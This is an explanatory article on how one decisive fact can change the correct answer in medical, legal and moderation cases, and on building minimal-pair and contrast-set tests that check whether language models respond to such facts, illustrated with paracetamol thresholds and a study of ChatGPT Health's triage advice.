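# How AI systems should act when one small fact changes the right answer

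## How one fact can change the right answer

Many decisions in medicine, law and online content moderation depend on a single detail. A courier may be guilty of a crime only if he knew what was in the parcel, and a post that repeats a slur may break a platform's rules if its author meant to abuse someone, but not if the author was reporting the abuse. People now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about cases like these. A fact is *decisive* in a case if changing it alone would change the correct answer. A reliable system has to answer differently when a decisive fact changes and give the same answer when only irrelevant details differ.

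Suppose a child has swallowed 2,100 mg of a medicine. A poison helpline sends children to hospital if they have taken 150 mg or more per kilogram of body weight, and advises keeping them at home otherwise. The 150 mg threshold is invented for this example, and nobody should apply it to a real child. If the child weighs 15 kg, the dose is 2,100 ÷ 15 = 140 mg per kg, and the child stays at home. If the child weighs 13 kg, the dose is about 162 mg per kg, and the child goes to hospital. The advice changes at 14 kg, where the dose is exactly 150 mg per kg. This is a *close case*, one in which a small change in the facts would change the correct answer.

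### Four structures that make an answer turn on one fact

Real numerical thresholds have more parts than the helpline's. *Out-of-hospital assessment and triage of paracetamol (acetaminophen) exposure* (Fox, Dalton and colleagues, 2025) sets out a guideline for the United States and Canada. Its panel advises sending a patient to the emergency department after 200 mg per kg or 10 g within 24 hours, whichever is less. The two limits are equal at 50 kg, so the patient's exact weight matters only below that. Above it, the limit is always 10 g. Timing matters too, because the panel set a lower limit of 150 mg per kg a day for doses spread over 48 hours. A child who takes 160 mg per kg in one day is under the 24-hour limit, but taking the same amount again the next day puts the child over the 48-hour limit.

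Other rules require every condition on a list to be met. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that succeeds only if the applicant is both a resident and employed. Strength on one condition cannot make up for failing the other, so ten years of steady work do not help a non-resident. Many criminal offences work the same way. A court must find both the forbidden act and the required state of mind, so a defendant who did everything alleged but lacked the necessary knowledge is not guilty of that offence.

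An exception overrides a rule's usual result. Under the Oregon Poison Center's *Treatment and Referral Guidelines for Acetaminophen Ingestions* (2024), a patient goes to a health care facility regardless of dose if the overdose was intentional, if there are symptoms such as vomiting, or if the patient also took a second toxic substance. An exception can also remove a consequence. In criminal law, self-defence can clear someone who meets every condition of an assault charge.

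A balancing test sets no fixed threshold for any single factor. The person deciding weighs several considerations against one another, often without stating how much each one counts. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* describes medical dilemmas of this kind, in which respect for the patient's own choices can conflict with the duties to help, to avoid harm and to treat people fairly. If a patient refuses an operation, a moderate risk from waiting may not outweigh the refusal when it is clear and informed, but may well outweigh it when the patient is too feverish to follow the explanation. Small changes affect the result only when the considerations are nearly balanced. A slight change in any one of them can then be enough, so a close case may contain several decisive facts.

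### The same fact can be decisive in one case and idle in another

Whether a fact matters depends on the rest of the case. Zhang and colleagues make this precise for rules built from conditions. They mark each condition as satisfied, not satisfied or unknown, and a fixed rule *A* combines the marks into a decision, *D* = *A*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ), which can be yes, no or "insufficient evidence". To find out whether one condition matters, one puts each of the three marks in its place, leaves the other conditions alone, and looks at whether *D* changes. For the application that requires both residency and employment, the results are these:

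| Residency | Employed | Not employed | Employment unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Yes | No | Insufficient evidence |
| Not satisfied | No | No | No |
| Unknown | Insufficient evidence | No | Insufficient evidence |

Residency decides the answer only for applicants who have a job. For an applicant without one, the answer is no in every row, so a clerk who misreads the residency papers doesn't change the outcome, and there is no point in asking for better papers.

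Zhang and colleagues point out that a piece of evidence may go missing without changing the condition it supports, because other evidence still supports it. For example, if a tax record proves residency, residency is still proven when a tenancy agreement is lost. A piece of evidence is therefore decisive only if it changes the state of a condition and that condition changes the decision in this case.

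The same is true of the child's weight. If the child had swallowed 600 mg, the dose would be 40 mg per kg at 15 kg and 46 at 13 kg, both far below the helpline's threshold. If the helpline also sent every deliberate overdose to hospital, and this one was deliberate, the child would go at either weight. So nobody can list the important facts in advance and train a system to attend only to those. The helpline's rule doesn't mention age, but *Management of paracetamol overdose using 12 Hour SNAP regime* (Griffiths, Lazner and colleagues, 2023), a guideline for an English children's hospital, counts an overdose as significant above 150 mg per kg in children under six and above 75 mg per kg in older children. Under that guideline, a dose of 100 mg per kg would be significant at age six but not at five.

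### Three reasons why a close case is hard

Sometimes the deciding fact is missing, as when the parent finds an empty bottle and does not know how full it was. The natural response is to ask for that fact. If nobody can supply it, a rule may have a fallback. The Oregon Poison Center refers a patient when the amount is unknown and could exceed the limit. If the bottle could never have held enough to reach the limit, the fallback does not apply, even though the amount is unknown.

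In other cases, someone gives the fact only roughly. Say the parent guesses that the child weighs 15 kg. *Is weight just a number?*, a study of the weight guidance that British ambulance crews use, cites a survey of 410 children in which 78% of parents' estimates were within 10% of the measured weight. If this guess is also within 10%, the child weighs between about 13.6 and 16.7 kg, and the dose is between about 126 and 154 mg per kg. The line falls inside that range, so the guess is not precise enough to show which side of the line the dose is on. If the child had swallowed 1,500 mg, the range would be 90 to 110 mg per kg, and the same guess would be precise enough.

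Wells, Goldstein and Bentley (2017), in *The accuracy of emergency weight estimation systems in children*, reviewed the research and found mixed evidence on how far to trust a parent's guess. In an Israeli study of 233 children, parents estimated weight well, and most accurately if they had weighed the child recently. In an American study of 100 children, estimates by parents, nurses and doctors were all unreliable. A helpline could reasonably ask when the child was last weighed. If a figure is imprecise, the remedy is to get a better measurement or, failing that, to calculate from the worst plausible figure. The Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne takes the second approach in its guideline *Paracetamol poisoning*, where it tells doctors to calculate the maximum possible dose per kilogram because stated doses are often unreliable.

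Even people who know every fact may disagree about where the line lies. A four-year-old who has taken 160 mg per kg of paracetamol in one go has had a significant overdose by the standard of Griffiths and colleagues, but is below the 200 mg per kg at which Fox and colleagues would send a patient to hospital. The two thresholds serve somewhat different decisions, since the lower, English one guides doctors whose patient has already arrived. But according to *A clinical and safety review of paracetamol and ibuprofen in children*, a threshold for liver damage in children has also been hard to establish, partly because families misremember how much the child took.

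Disagreement can be more fundamental on ethical questions. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, three language models wrote 1,248 ethically complex questions, and twelve physicians each answered about a tenth of them. The physicians agreed with one another 55.9% of the time. The models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time, but this is not evidence that they were right, because systems that learned from similar text may share the same tendencies. More accurate measurement does not help with this kind of dispute. It helps to state which standard the answer follows, or to leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

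A model's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. A system in doubt can *abstain*, which means declining to give a verdict, or *defer*, which means passing the decision to a person or another system. How much doubt should lead it to do either depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The right next step also depends on the cause of the doubt. Confidence of 55% could reflect an unknown weight, a guessed weight or a dispute between guidelines, and a set of scales would help only in the first two cases.

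### The correct boundary and the model boundary

The *correct boundary* is the line between cases that call for different answers under the governing rule or standard. For the child who swallowed 2,100 mg, it lies at 14 kg. The *model boundary* is the line at which a model's own answer changes, and it may lie somewhere else. For example, a model might switch from "stay at home" to "go to hospital" only when the weight drops below 13.5 kg. It would give the right answer at 13 kg and at 15 kg, so testing only those weights would not reveal the error. At 13.8 kg, where the dose is 152 mg per kg, it would wrongly answer "stay at home". A model boundary can also exist where there is no correct boundary, as when the advice changes because the parent writes in broken English.

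Two opposite errors follow. A model can ignore a decisive fact, or it can react to an irrelevant one.

In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital and medical school, and their colleagues found clear examples of the first error. They changed a detail in well-known medical ethics problems, and some models apparently still answered the familiar version. In one problem, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. The researchers removed the conflict by saying the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. Another problem was based on an old riddle in which a surgeon cannot operate on an injured boy because he is her son. The new version stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

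The opposite error often involves personal details. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) examines answers that shift with a user's demographic details when those details are irrelevant to the task, and argues that models do not yet use such information with the right discretion. A blanket rule to ignore personal details would also exclude a child's age when the treatment depends on it. Both errors can occur in the same system. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, found that existing legal models react to legally irrelevant variations and also often fail to tell related offences apart.

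Research on image recognition suggests that training a model to be steadier can make it miss changes that matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural networks were both too sensitive to changes irrelevant to their task and too insensitive to relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then showed that reducing one of these problems can worsen the other. In one example, the researchers altered 20 pixels in a picture of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, but overly steady models still classified it as a 3. Another model was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep its correct answer after any alteration below a set size. On images that the researchers altered by hand within that size,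 it agreed with human readers only 12% of the time.

The size of a change does not reliably show how much it matters. Let ε* be the size of the smallest alteration that turns a given picture into a different digit. If training makes the model ignore every alteration up to some size ε, and ε is larger than ε*, the model learns to ignore some alterations that matter. If ε is smaller than ε*, larger but meaningless alterations can still change the model's answer. The same problem occurs in text. Replacing "15 kg" with "13 kg" changes one character and reverses the advice, while a parent can rewrite the whole message without changing the case. Tramèr and colleagues used simple digit classifiers, so their experiments do not measure how strongly the trade-off affects language models. But the reasoning applies wherever training rewards a model for keeping its answer the same, regardless of which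 changes matter.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) measured the two errors separately in language models, calling them *inertia* and *over-flip*. Each model answered a logic problem, then answered again after one premise was added, removed or replaced. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, got 67% of the original problems right but only 47% of the edited ones. When it had answered correctly at first and the edit should have changed its answer, it kept the old answer 60% of the time. It never changed a correct answer because of an irrelevant addition, so its over-flip rate was zero. It was right every time a supporting fact was added, and wrong every time one was removed or a contrary fact was added. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, also had an over-flip rate of zero, but only because it answered "uncertain" to every edited problem. It still scored 40%, because "uncertain" was the correct answer to some of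 them. The test used only 30 problems and models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the percentages don't show how well current systems would do.

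## Building and scoring test cases that differ by one fact

In linguistics, a *minimal pair* is two words that differ in one sound and have different meanings, such as "bat" and "pat". Researchers apply the same idea to testing AI systems by writing two versions of a case that differ in one detail, giving each version to the model, and comparing its answers with the correct ones. The answer should change after a *should-change edit*, which alters a decisive fact, and stay the same after a *should-not-change edit*, which leaves every relevant fact unchanged. A good test needs both kinds, since a model that never changes its answer would pass a test with only should-not-change edits.

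### Writing and checking a pair

The tester starts from a real case and writes down the rule that governs it. They need the rule to know which edits should change the answer and whether the fact they plan to edit is decisive in this case.

The tester then edits one fact and writes a matching edit that should change nothing. For the child who swallowed 2,100 mg, under the invented rule of 150 mg per kg, the versions could look like this:

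| Version | Weight | Address | Dose | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 kg | 15 Mill Road | 140 mg per kg | Stay at home |
| Should-change edit | 13 kg | 15 Mill Road | 162 mg per kg | Go to hospital |
| Should-not-change edit | 15 kg | 13 Mill Road | 140 mg per kg | Stay at home |

Both edits replace a 15 with a 13, so they change the text by the same amount. If the model recommends sending the child to hospital whichever edit is made, its answer depends on something other than the dose.

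Changing only one fact takes care, because the facts of a real case depend on one another. *PROSE* (2026), which studies models that lean towards guilty verdicts, gives instructions for turning a guilty case into an innocent one. The editor keeps the legal doctrine fixed, changes one element of the offence, and replaces any sentence that contradicts the change. For example, an editor who adds that a courier did not know what was in the parcel must also replace a sentence saying that he packed the drugs himself. The change must cover every act that could support the charge, so if the courier made three deliveries, he must not have known what was in any of them. The editor may not add a separate defence, such as self-defence or mental disorder.

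Software can catch some careless edits. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), a language model accepts an edit only if it replaces one value and leaves the rest of the statement unchanged. It rejects a change from "48" to "48 of her closest friends" because that adds information. Some legal tests go further and check formally that the decisive edit changes the outcome and the control edit does not.

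Next, experts label each version without seeing the other. Someone who sees both can spot the edited fact and may assume the answers should differ. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) used a set of Dutch sentences that native speakers had rated for acceptability, with each rater seeing only one sentence of a pair.

Checking labels with a language model saves expensive expert time, but the model can miss most of the doubtful labels even when it usually agrees with people. Tang and Qu tested models on grammar pairs for which they had every individual human judgment. On the English pairs, models that picked the better sentence agreed with the human majority about 94–95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose official label had failed to win a human majority, while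 a single human judge caught 47%. The models' overall agreement was high because their choices tended to match the official labels, most of which were right.

Deleting every pair that a model flags also makes the test easier for models. When Tang and Qu removed the pairs that their main AI checker had flagged in English and Quebec French, the scores of ten small open models rose by 5.6 points. Removing as many pairs at random made no difference. Many of the deleted pairs had labels that people agreed with but the models got wrong. This evidence comes from grammar, but models may well share mistakes about medicine or law too. So a person should check each flagged pair before anyone deletes it.

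The tester then discards pairs in which anything besides the intended fact changed. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows how often this can happen. Two language models rewrote American consumers' complaints about financial companies in the styles of people of different ages, education levels and incomes, with instructions to keep every fact. Two other models compared a sample of rewrites with the originals. One found a change that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of the rewrites, and the other in 11.7%. The checkers disagreed so much that one would not have been enough. Priest also tested the checkers on 100 edits written to change a fact, and required each checker to flag at least 80% of them.

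Finally, the tester asks the model about each version in a fresh conversation. If both versions appear in the same conversation, the model can compare them, and its first answer may influence its second. Separate conversations are also closer to real use, because a parent who calls a helpline normally describes one child once.

### Contrast sets

Researchers had used pairs like these for years before *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed them as a standard addition to any test of language understanding, because test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases and share the same accidental patterns. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the second sentence follows from the first. A model can use that pattern to score well without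 understanding either sentence.

As a remedy, Gardner and colleagues had people who knew a dataset well make small edits to its test cases, usually to change the correct answer. The edited versions of one original case form a *contrast set*. The editors worked without looking at any model's answers, so that the cases would not target one model's weaknesses. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues advised against automating this work, because software can make edits that keep the answer the same, but making edits that change it usually requires a system that can already do the task.

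They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The last column gives the share of contrast sets in which the model got every case right, including the original.

| Dataset | Task | Original cases | Edited cases | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
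| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Whom or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
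| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every score fell, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The rows can't be compared with one another because the datasets use different measures and some contrast sets contain more cases than others. On four of the datasets, members of the team answered cases they had not written, and their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited cases were not simply harder for everyone. All the models are from 2020 or earlier, so these results are part of the method's history but provide little evidence about current systems.

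### Three scores

*Pair accuracy* is the share of minimal pairs in which the model gets both cases right. The *rate of correct change* is the share of should-change pairs in which the model gets the edited case right, counting only pairs whose original it answered correctly. The *rate of stability* is the share of should-not-change pairs in which the model gives the same answer to both versions. This rate needs to be reported with accuracy because the model can give the same wrong answer twice.

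Pair accuracy can't be worked out from the two separate accuracies. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 originals and on 60 of the 100 edited cases. It has failed 10 originals and 40 edited cases. If the 10 failed originals all belong to pairs whose edited case it also failed, 60 pairs are fully right. If they all belong to other pairs, only 50 are. In general, if *a* and *b* are the two accuracies and *P* is the pair accuracy,

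*a* + *b* − 1 ≤ *P* ≤ min(*a*, *b*),

and *P* can never be below zero. In the example, pair accuracy lies between 50% and 60%, and the rate of correct change lies between 50/90 and 60/90, or 56% and 67%. The model's average accuracy over all 200 cases is 75% either way.

Pair accuracy is a stricter score than accuracy on individual cases. If there are two possible answers and every edit should change the answer, a model that always says "hospital" gets half the cases right but has a pair accuracy of zero. A model that guesses at random also gets about half the cases right, and its pair accuracy is about 25%.

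The formula can also show how a model fails. Each IMDb contrast set held one original and one edited review, so the last column for IMDb is pair accuracy. The scores of 93.8% and 84.2% imply a minimum pair accuracy of about 78%, and the model scored 77.8%, so it almost never got both versions of a review wrong. With only two labels, getting exactly one version wrong means giving both the same label. In nearly all the pairs it failed, then, the model did not change its answer when it should have.

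Scores for paraphrases and for edits that change the meaning should also be reported separately. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tested an AI agent that answers questions from documents. The agent responded correctly to 92.21% of paraphrases, but to an average of only 69.36% across four kinds of edit that changed the meaning. A combined score would have hidden this gap of about 23 points. One of the meaning-changing edits deleted the passage that gave a company founder's birthplace, after which the agent was supposed to stop naming the city.

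### How many answers would have changed anyway

Language models' output is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. A *noise baseline* measures how often this happens. Suppose 8% of answers change when the tester asks the same question again, and 12% change after an irrelevant edit. The edit then accounts for only about 4 of those 12 percentage points.

Even those 4 points could be chance, since they amount to only four answers in a test of 100 cases. With rates like these, the tester would need roughly 450 cases for each rate for the difference to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance.

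Asking again captures only one source of noise, because every edit also changes the wording, and models can react to wording alone. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested each edit against a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. The study swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender should not affect the diagnosis. A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) changed 14.9% of its answers after the swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, so the swap had no detectable effect of its own. A model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

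The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues asked whether patients could look after themselves at home, the answers changed in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and in 14% when it altered 60%. A mismatched comparison would therefore understate the effect of an edit smaller than the paraphrase and overstate the effect of a larger one.

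Yang and colleagues also re-examined the dataset from MedPerturb, which had reported that models' treatment advice was sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They asked two models three treatment questions about each of 100 patients, made four kinds of edit, and measured the effects in five ways. Only 5 of the 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond that of a paraphrase. All five involved the smaller model and text with added exclamations and words such as "really". When they compared the edits only with the noise from asking the same question again, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a significant effect, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

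A demanding baseline could hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues checked theirs with an edit that changes the correct answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model's answers changed in 87% of cases and the larger model's in 96%, far more often than after a paraphrase.

Counting changed answers can miss subtler effects. In one experiment, researchers swapped the gender in short biographies and asked a model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Yet changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by roughly 40%. The model usually gave one answer such a high probability that this shift did not change its choice. Comparing probabilities therefore reveals more than comparing answers, but they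 are unavailable for many commercial models.

An effect may exist even if the test finds none beyond the baseline. With 100 patients, a test can miss a modest effect, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the baseline too high. A high baseline is also a problem in itself, because a model that changes 14% of its diagnoses when a sentence is reworded is unreliable for patients of either gender.

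Priest's results show why bias against a group and instability in individual decisions need separate figures. Complaints in the style of older, college-educated or wealthier writers received slightly more generous remedies, but no group's chance of a payment differed from another's by more than half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint in different styles received different decisions about payment 2.6–6.3% of the time. The three systems still responded 49 to 387 times as strongly to relevant facts as to style.

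### Whether steadier models miss more

One response to this instability is to train models to ignore small changes, but they may then also ignore changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues measured this trade-off on their altered pictures of digits. When changing a few pixels made people read a different digit, an ordinary image classifier's answer matched the new reading 80% of the time. The answers of five classifiers designed to resist small alterations matched it only 27–58% of the time. All six classifiers scored 99% on unaltered pictures, so a standard test would not have revealed the loss.

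The size of a change is a poor guide to its meaning, but a better measure is hard to build. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a measure that always places pictures of the same digit closer together than pictures of different digits is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A measure for messages to the helpline would likewise have to apply the helpline's rule to tell which changes matter.

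Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same trade-off in two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. An automated attack replaced words with synonyms, which should not change the answer, and the researchers counted how often it could make a correct model change its answer. A second attack replaced one word with its opposite, which should usually change the answer, and they counted how often the model kept its old answer. Both error rates appear below, in percent, for four kinds of training.

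| Training | BERT: wrong change | BERT: missed change | RoBERTa: wrong change | RoBERTa: missed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37 | 57 | 31 | 56 |
| On altered examples (A2T) | 22 | 57 | 20 | 57 |
| On random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 11 | 63 | 10 | 67 |
| On both kinds of edit | 26 | 34 | 28 | 33 |

SAFER, the method that made the models steadiest, also made them miss more changes. BERT's accuracy on unedited cases fell only from 84.0% to 83.8%, so the problem again did not show up in the ordinary score. A2T, the milder method, reduced wrong changes and left missed changes almost the same. Training on paired examples of both kinds avoided the trade-off and reduced both errors. Some of the missed changes may not be real errors, because replacing a word with its opposite does not always change the correct answer.

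There is less evidence on newer models. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters to handle differently worded instructions. The gains were modest, and the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40–57% of performance. The models were still far from too consistent across wordings, but the experiment did not measure whether they had become less responsive to facts. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent, but treats it as an open question when such training helps and when it makes a model harmfully rigid.

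A model may become steadier without retraining. Priest had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite every complaint in one plain style before deciding it. This removed 94% of the gap between education levels and 87% of the gap between income levels, and the model kept nearly all of its sensitivity to the facts. However, individual decisions became no more stable, and the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps in another system. Anyone who makes a model steadier, by any method, should therefore measure its rate of correct change before and after.

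### When a good or bad score misleads

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal that a model's decision boundary is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right. The model that switches its advice at 13.5 kg instead of 14 kg would pass a test pair of 15 kg and 13 kg but fail a closer pair, such as 14.2 kg and 13.8 kg. Using pairs at several distances from the correct threshold narrows the range in which an error can go undetected, though no finite set of pairs covers every combination of facts.

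A test can also misrepresent what a model does in ordinary use. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, studied tests in which an English–German translation system rates two prepared translations, one correct and one slightly wrong. They deliberately included mistakes that such systems hardly ever make, such as replacing a noun with "Ding", the German for "thing". When people had written the correct translations, a small system rated the version with "Ding" higher 5.3% of the time, and a version with a rare grammatical error higher 8.8% of the time. Someone relying on this test would wrongly conclude that the system makes these mistakes when it translates. When the correct translations were machine-written, and so closer to the system's own output, the figures fell to 1.3% and 0.4%.

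Each of their pairs consisted of two answers to one question, but a test of decisive facts uses two questions, so the result only partly applies. It is still a reason to have a model write its advice as it would for a real patient, instead of rating two prepared verdicts, and to use test cases that read like the messages the model will receive. Unusual wording is still useful for testing how a model handles unusual input.

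Labels are another weak point, because the most informative pairs are borderline cases, where experts are most likely to disagree. Even in the grammar tests that Tang and Qu examined, 5.5% of the English pairs and 6.6% of the Quebec French pairs had an official label without majority support among native speakers. These labels aren't necessarily wrong, since dialects differ. But if 5% of individual labels are wrong, and the errors are independent, about 10% of pairs contain at least one wrong label, and a perfect model would have a pair accuracy of only about 90%.

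A tester can have experts take the same test to show what score is realistic. The tester can also report contested pairs separately. Some medical benchmarks instead keep only cases where physicians' verdicts stay stable, which makes the labels more trustworthy but may remove some of the closest cases.

A model may also have seen the test cases in training. If it has seen only the original, it may repeat the familiar answer and miss the edit, as some models apparently did with the altered ethics problems in the Mount Sinai study. Its score will then be lower than it would be on new cases. If it has seen both versions with their answers, its score may be too high. Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of the training data because a model could learn new shortcuts from them. But they published the sets, so later models may have trained on them. The safest course is to write new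 pairs and keep them private. This is easy for a numerical rule like the helpline's, because software can generate new weights and doses for every test and calculate the correct answers.

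## Testing medical triage

Triage is the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. It suits tests in which one fact changes the right answer, because the answers form a short scale, from staying at home to going to an emergency department, and guidelines often specify which finding moves a patient up a level. *Under-triage*, recommending less urgent care than the case needs, can delay treatment that would have saved a life. *Over-triage*, recommending more urgent care than the case needs, wastes patients' time and money and crowds emergency departments.

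### The ChatGPT Health study

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Researchers at Mount Sinai, two of whom had also worked on the altered ethics problems, began testing it two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as lab results, vital signs and examination findings.

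They then ran each version under 16 conditions, which combined four factors: whether the message described the patient as Black, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. This produced 30 × 2 × 16 = 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

The prompt required a short explanation, a confidence figure and one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. It also required the system to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. The study log lists the underlying model as GPT-5-mini in its "thinking" mode.

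Three physicians on the team set the correct answers from published guidelines and agreed with one another almost perfectly. Half of the 60 written cases, or vignettes, had a single correct letter. For the other half, which the team called edge cases, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring letters. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health was right on the vignettes with one correct letter, in percent.

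| Correct advice | Responses | Right overall | Right with objective data | Right without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2 | 65.6 | 4.7 |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0 | 96.9 | 89.1 |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9 | 86.2 | 67.5 |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4 | 43.8 | 53.1 |

The system did best in the middle of the scale. It told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, and it told 52% of the emergency patients to see a doctor within a day or two. Its stated confidence was little help in spotting the errors, averaging 79% when the system was right and 76% when it was wrong.

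Some of the over-triage in the home-care scenarios may be a sensible response to a missing decisive fact. The physicians used the same correct answer for a scenario with and without the test results, so they treated removing the results as a should-not-change edit. But one of the home-care scenarios is blood in the urine after exercise, which is easier to dismiss once tests have ruled out other causes. A system that hasn't seen any results has a better reason to send the patient to a doctor.

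### Two scenarios behind the 52%

The 52% that became the study's headline figure represents 33 of 64 responses, all from two scenarios. For an asthma attack, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 13 of 16 responses with objective data and 15 of 16 without. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes, it under-triaged in 5 of 16 responses with objective data and none without.

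After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four more with classic symptoms: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%. Both the original 52% and the pooled 17% depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often the system misses emergencies in general. The team also ran the extra cases more than two weeks after the first set, and OpenAI may have updated the system in between.

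A reviewer of the paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues pointed out that most of the changes across the 16 conditions hardly affected the answers. The 64 responses are therefore close to what you would get by asking four questions 16 times each. They show fairly precisely how the system handled those four vignettes, but they are weak evidence about other emergencies.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognises textbook emergencies but misses cases where the danger lies in how the illness is developing. Their asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of an inhaler. The patient's peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, was 320 litres a minute, 62% of a personal best of 520. Oxygen was slightly low and carbon dioxide slightly high. The researchers regard this combination as a sign that the patient's breathing may soon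 fail. ChatGPT Health's explanations focused on reassuring signs, above all that the patient could still speak in full sentences. These explanations are only a clue to the cause of the error, because a model's account of its reasons may not match what determined its answer. The same is true of its account of what would have changed the answer.

### The ketoacidosis case lies at the line

The ketoacidosis scenario describes a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty, urinates a lot and feels slightly sick, but is alert and can keep down sips of water. Ramaswamy and colleagues state in their supplementary notes that the lab results meet the American Diabetes Association's diagnostic criteria. *Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes* (Umpierrez, Davis and colleagues, 2024) sets out the latest criteria, which come from a panel representing that association and four other organisations.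 A diagnosis requires all three of the conditions below.

When the body lacks insulin, it burns fat instead of sugar and makes acids called ketones, mainly beta-hydroxybutyrate. As these acids build up, the blood's pH falls, and so does its level of bicarbonate, which neutralises acid.

| Condition | 2024 cut-off | Patient's value | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or high glucose | Known diabetes, or glucose of at least 200 mg/dL | Type 1 diabetes; glucose 320 | Yes |
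| Raised ketones | Beta-hydroxybutyrate of at least 3.0 mmol/L | 2.8 | No, by 0.2 |
| Acidosis | pH below 7.30 or bicarbonate below 18 mmol/L | pH 7.31; bicarbonate 18 | No, by 0.01 on pH; bicarbonate is exactly at the limit |

On a strict reading, then, the patient meets only one of the three conditions and does not have ketoacidosis.

Whether the patient has acidosis depends on whether a bicarbonate of exactly 18 counts. In their advice on a related condition, Umpierrez and colleagues describe a patient with a pH of at least 7.3 and bicarbonate of at least 18 as having no acidosis. *Simulation-Based Development, Stress Testing, and External Physiological Benchmarking*, which describes an early-warning system for ketoacidosis, also applies the 2024 criteria with a limit of "below 18". But the panel's own severity table gives a bicarbonate range of 15–18 for mild ketoacidosis, which includes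 18. If 18 counts, the patient has acidosis, and only the ketone level, 0.2 too low, prevents the diagnosis. The previous criteria, from 2009, accepted any positive ketone test, and under them the patient would have missed the diagnosis only on pH, by 0.01.

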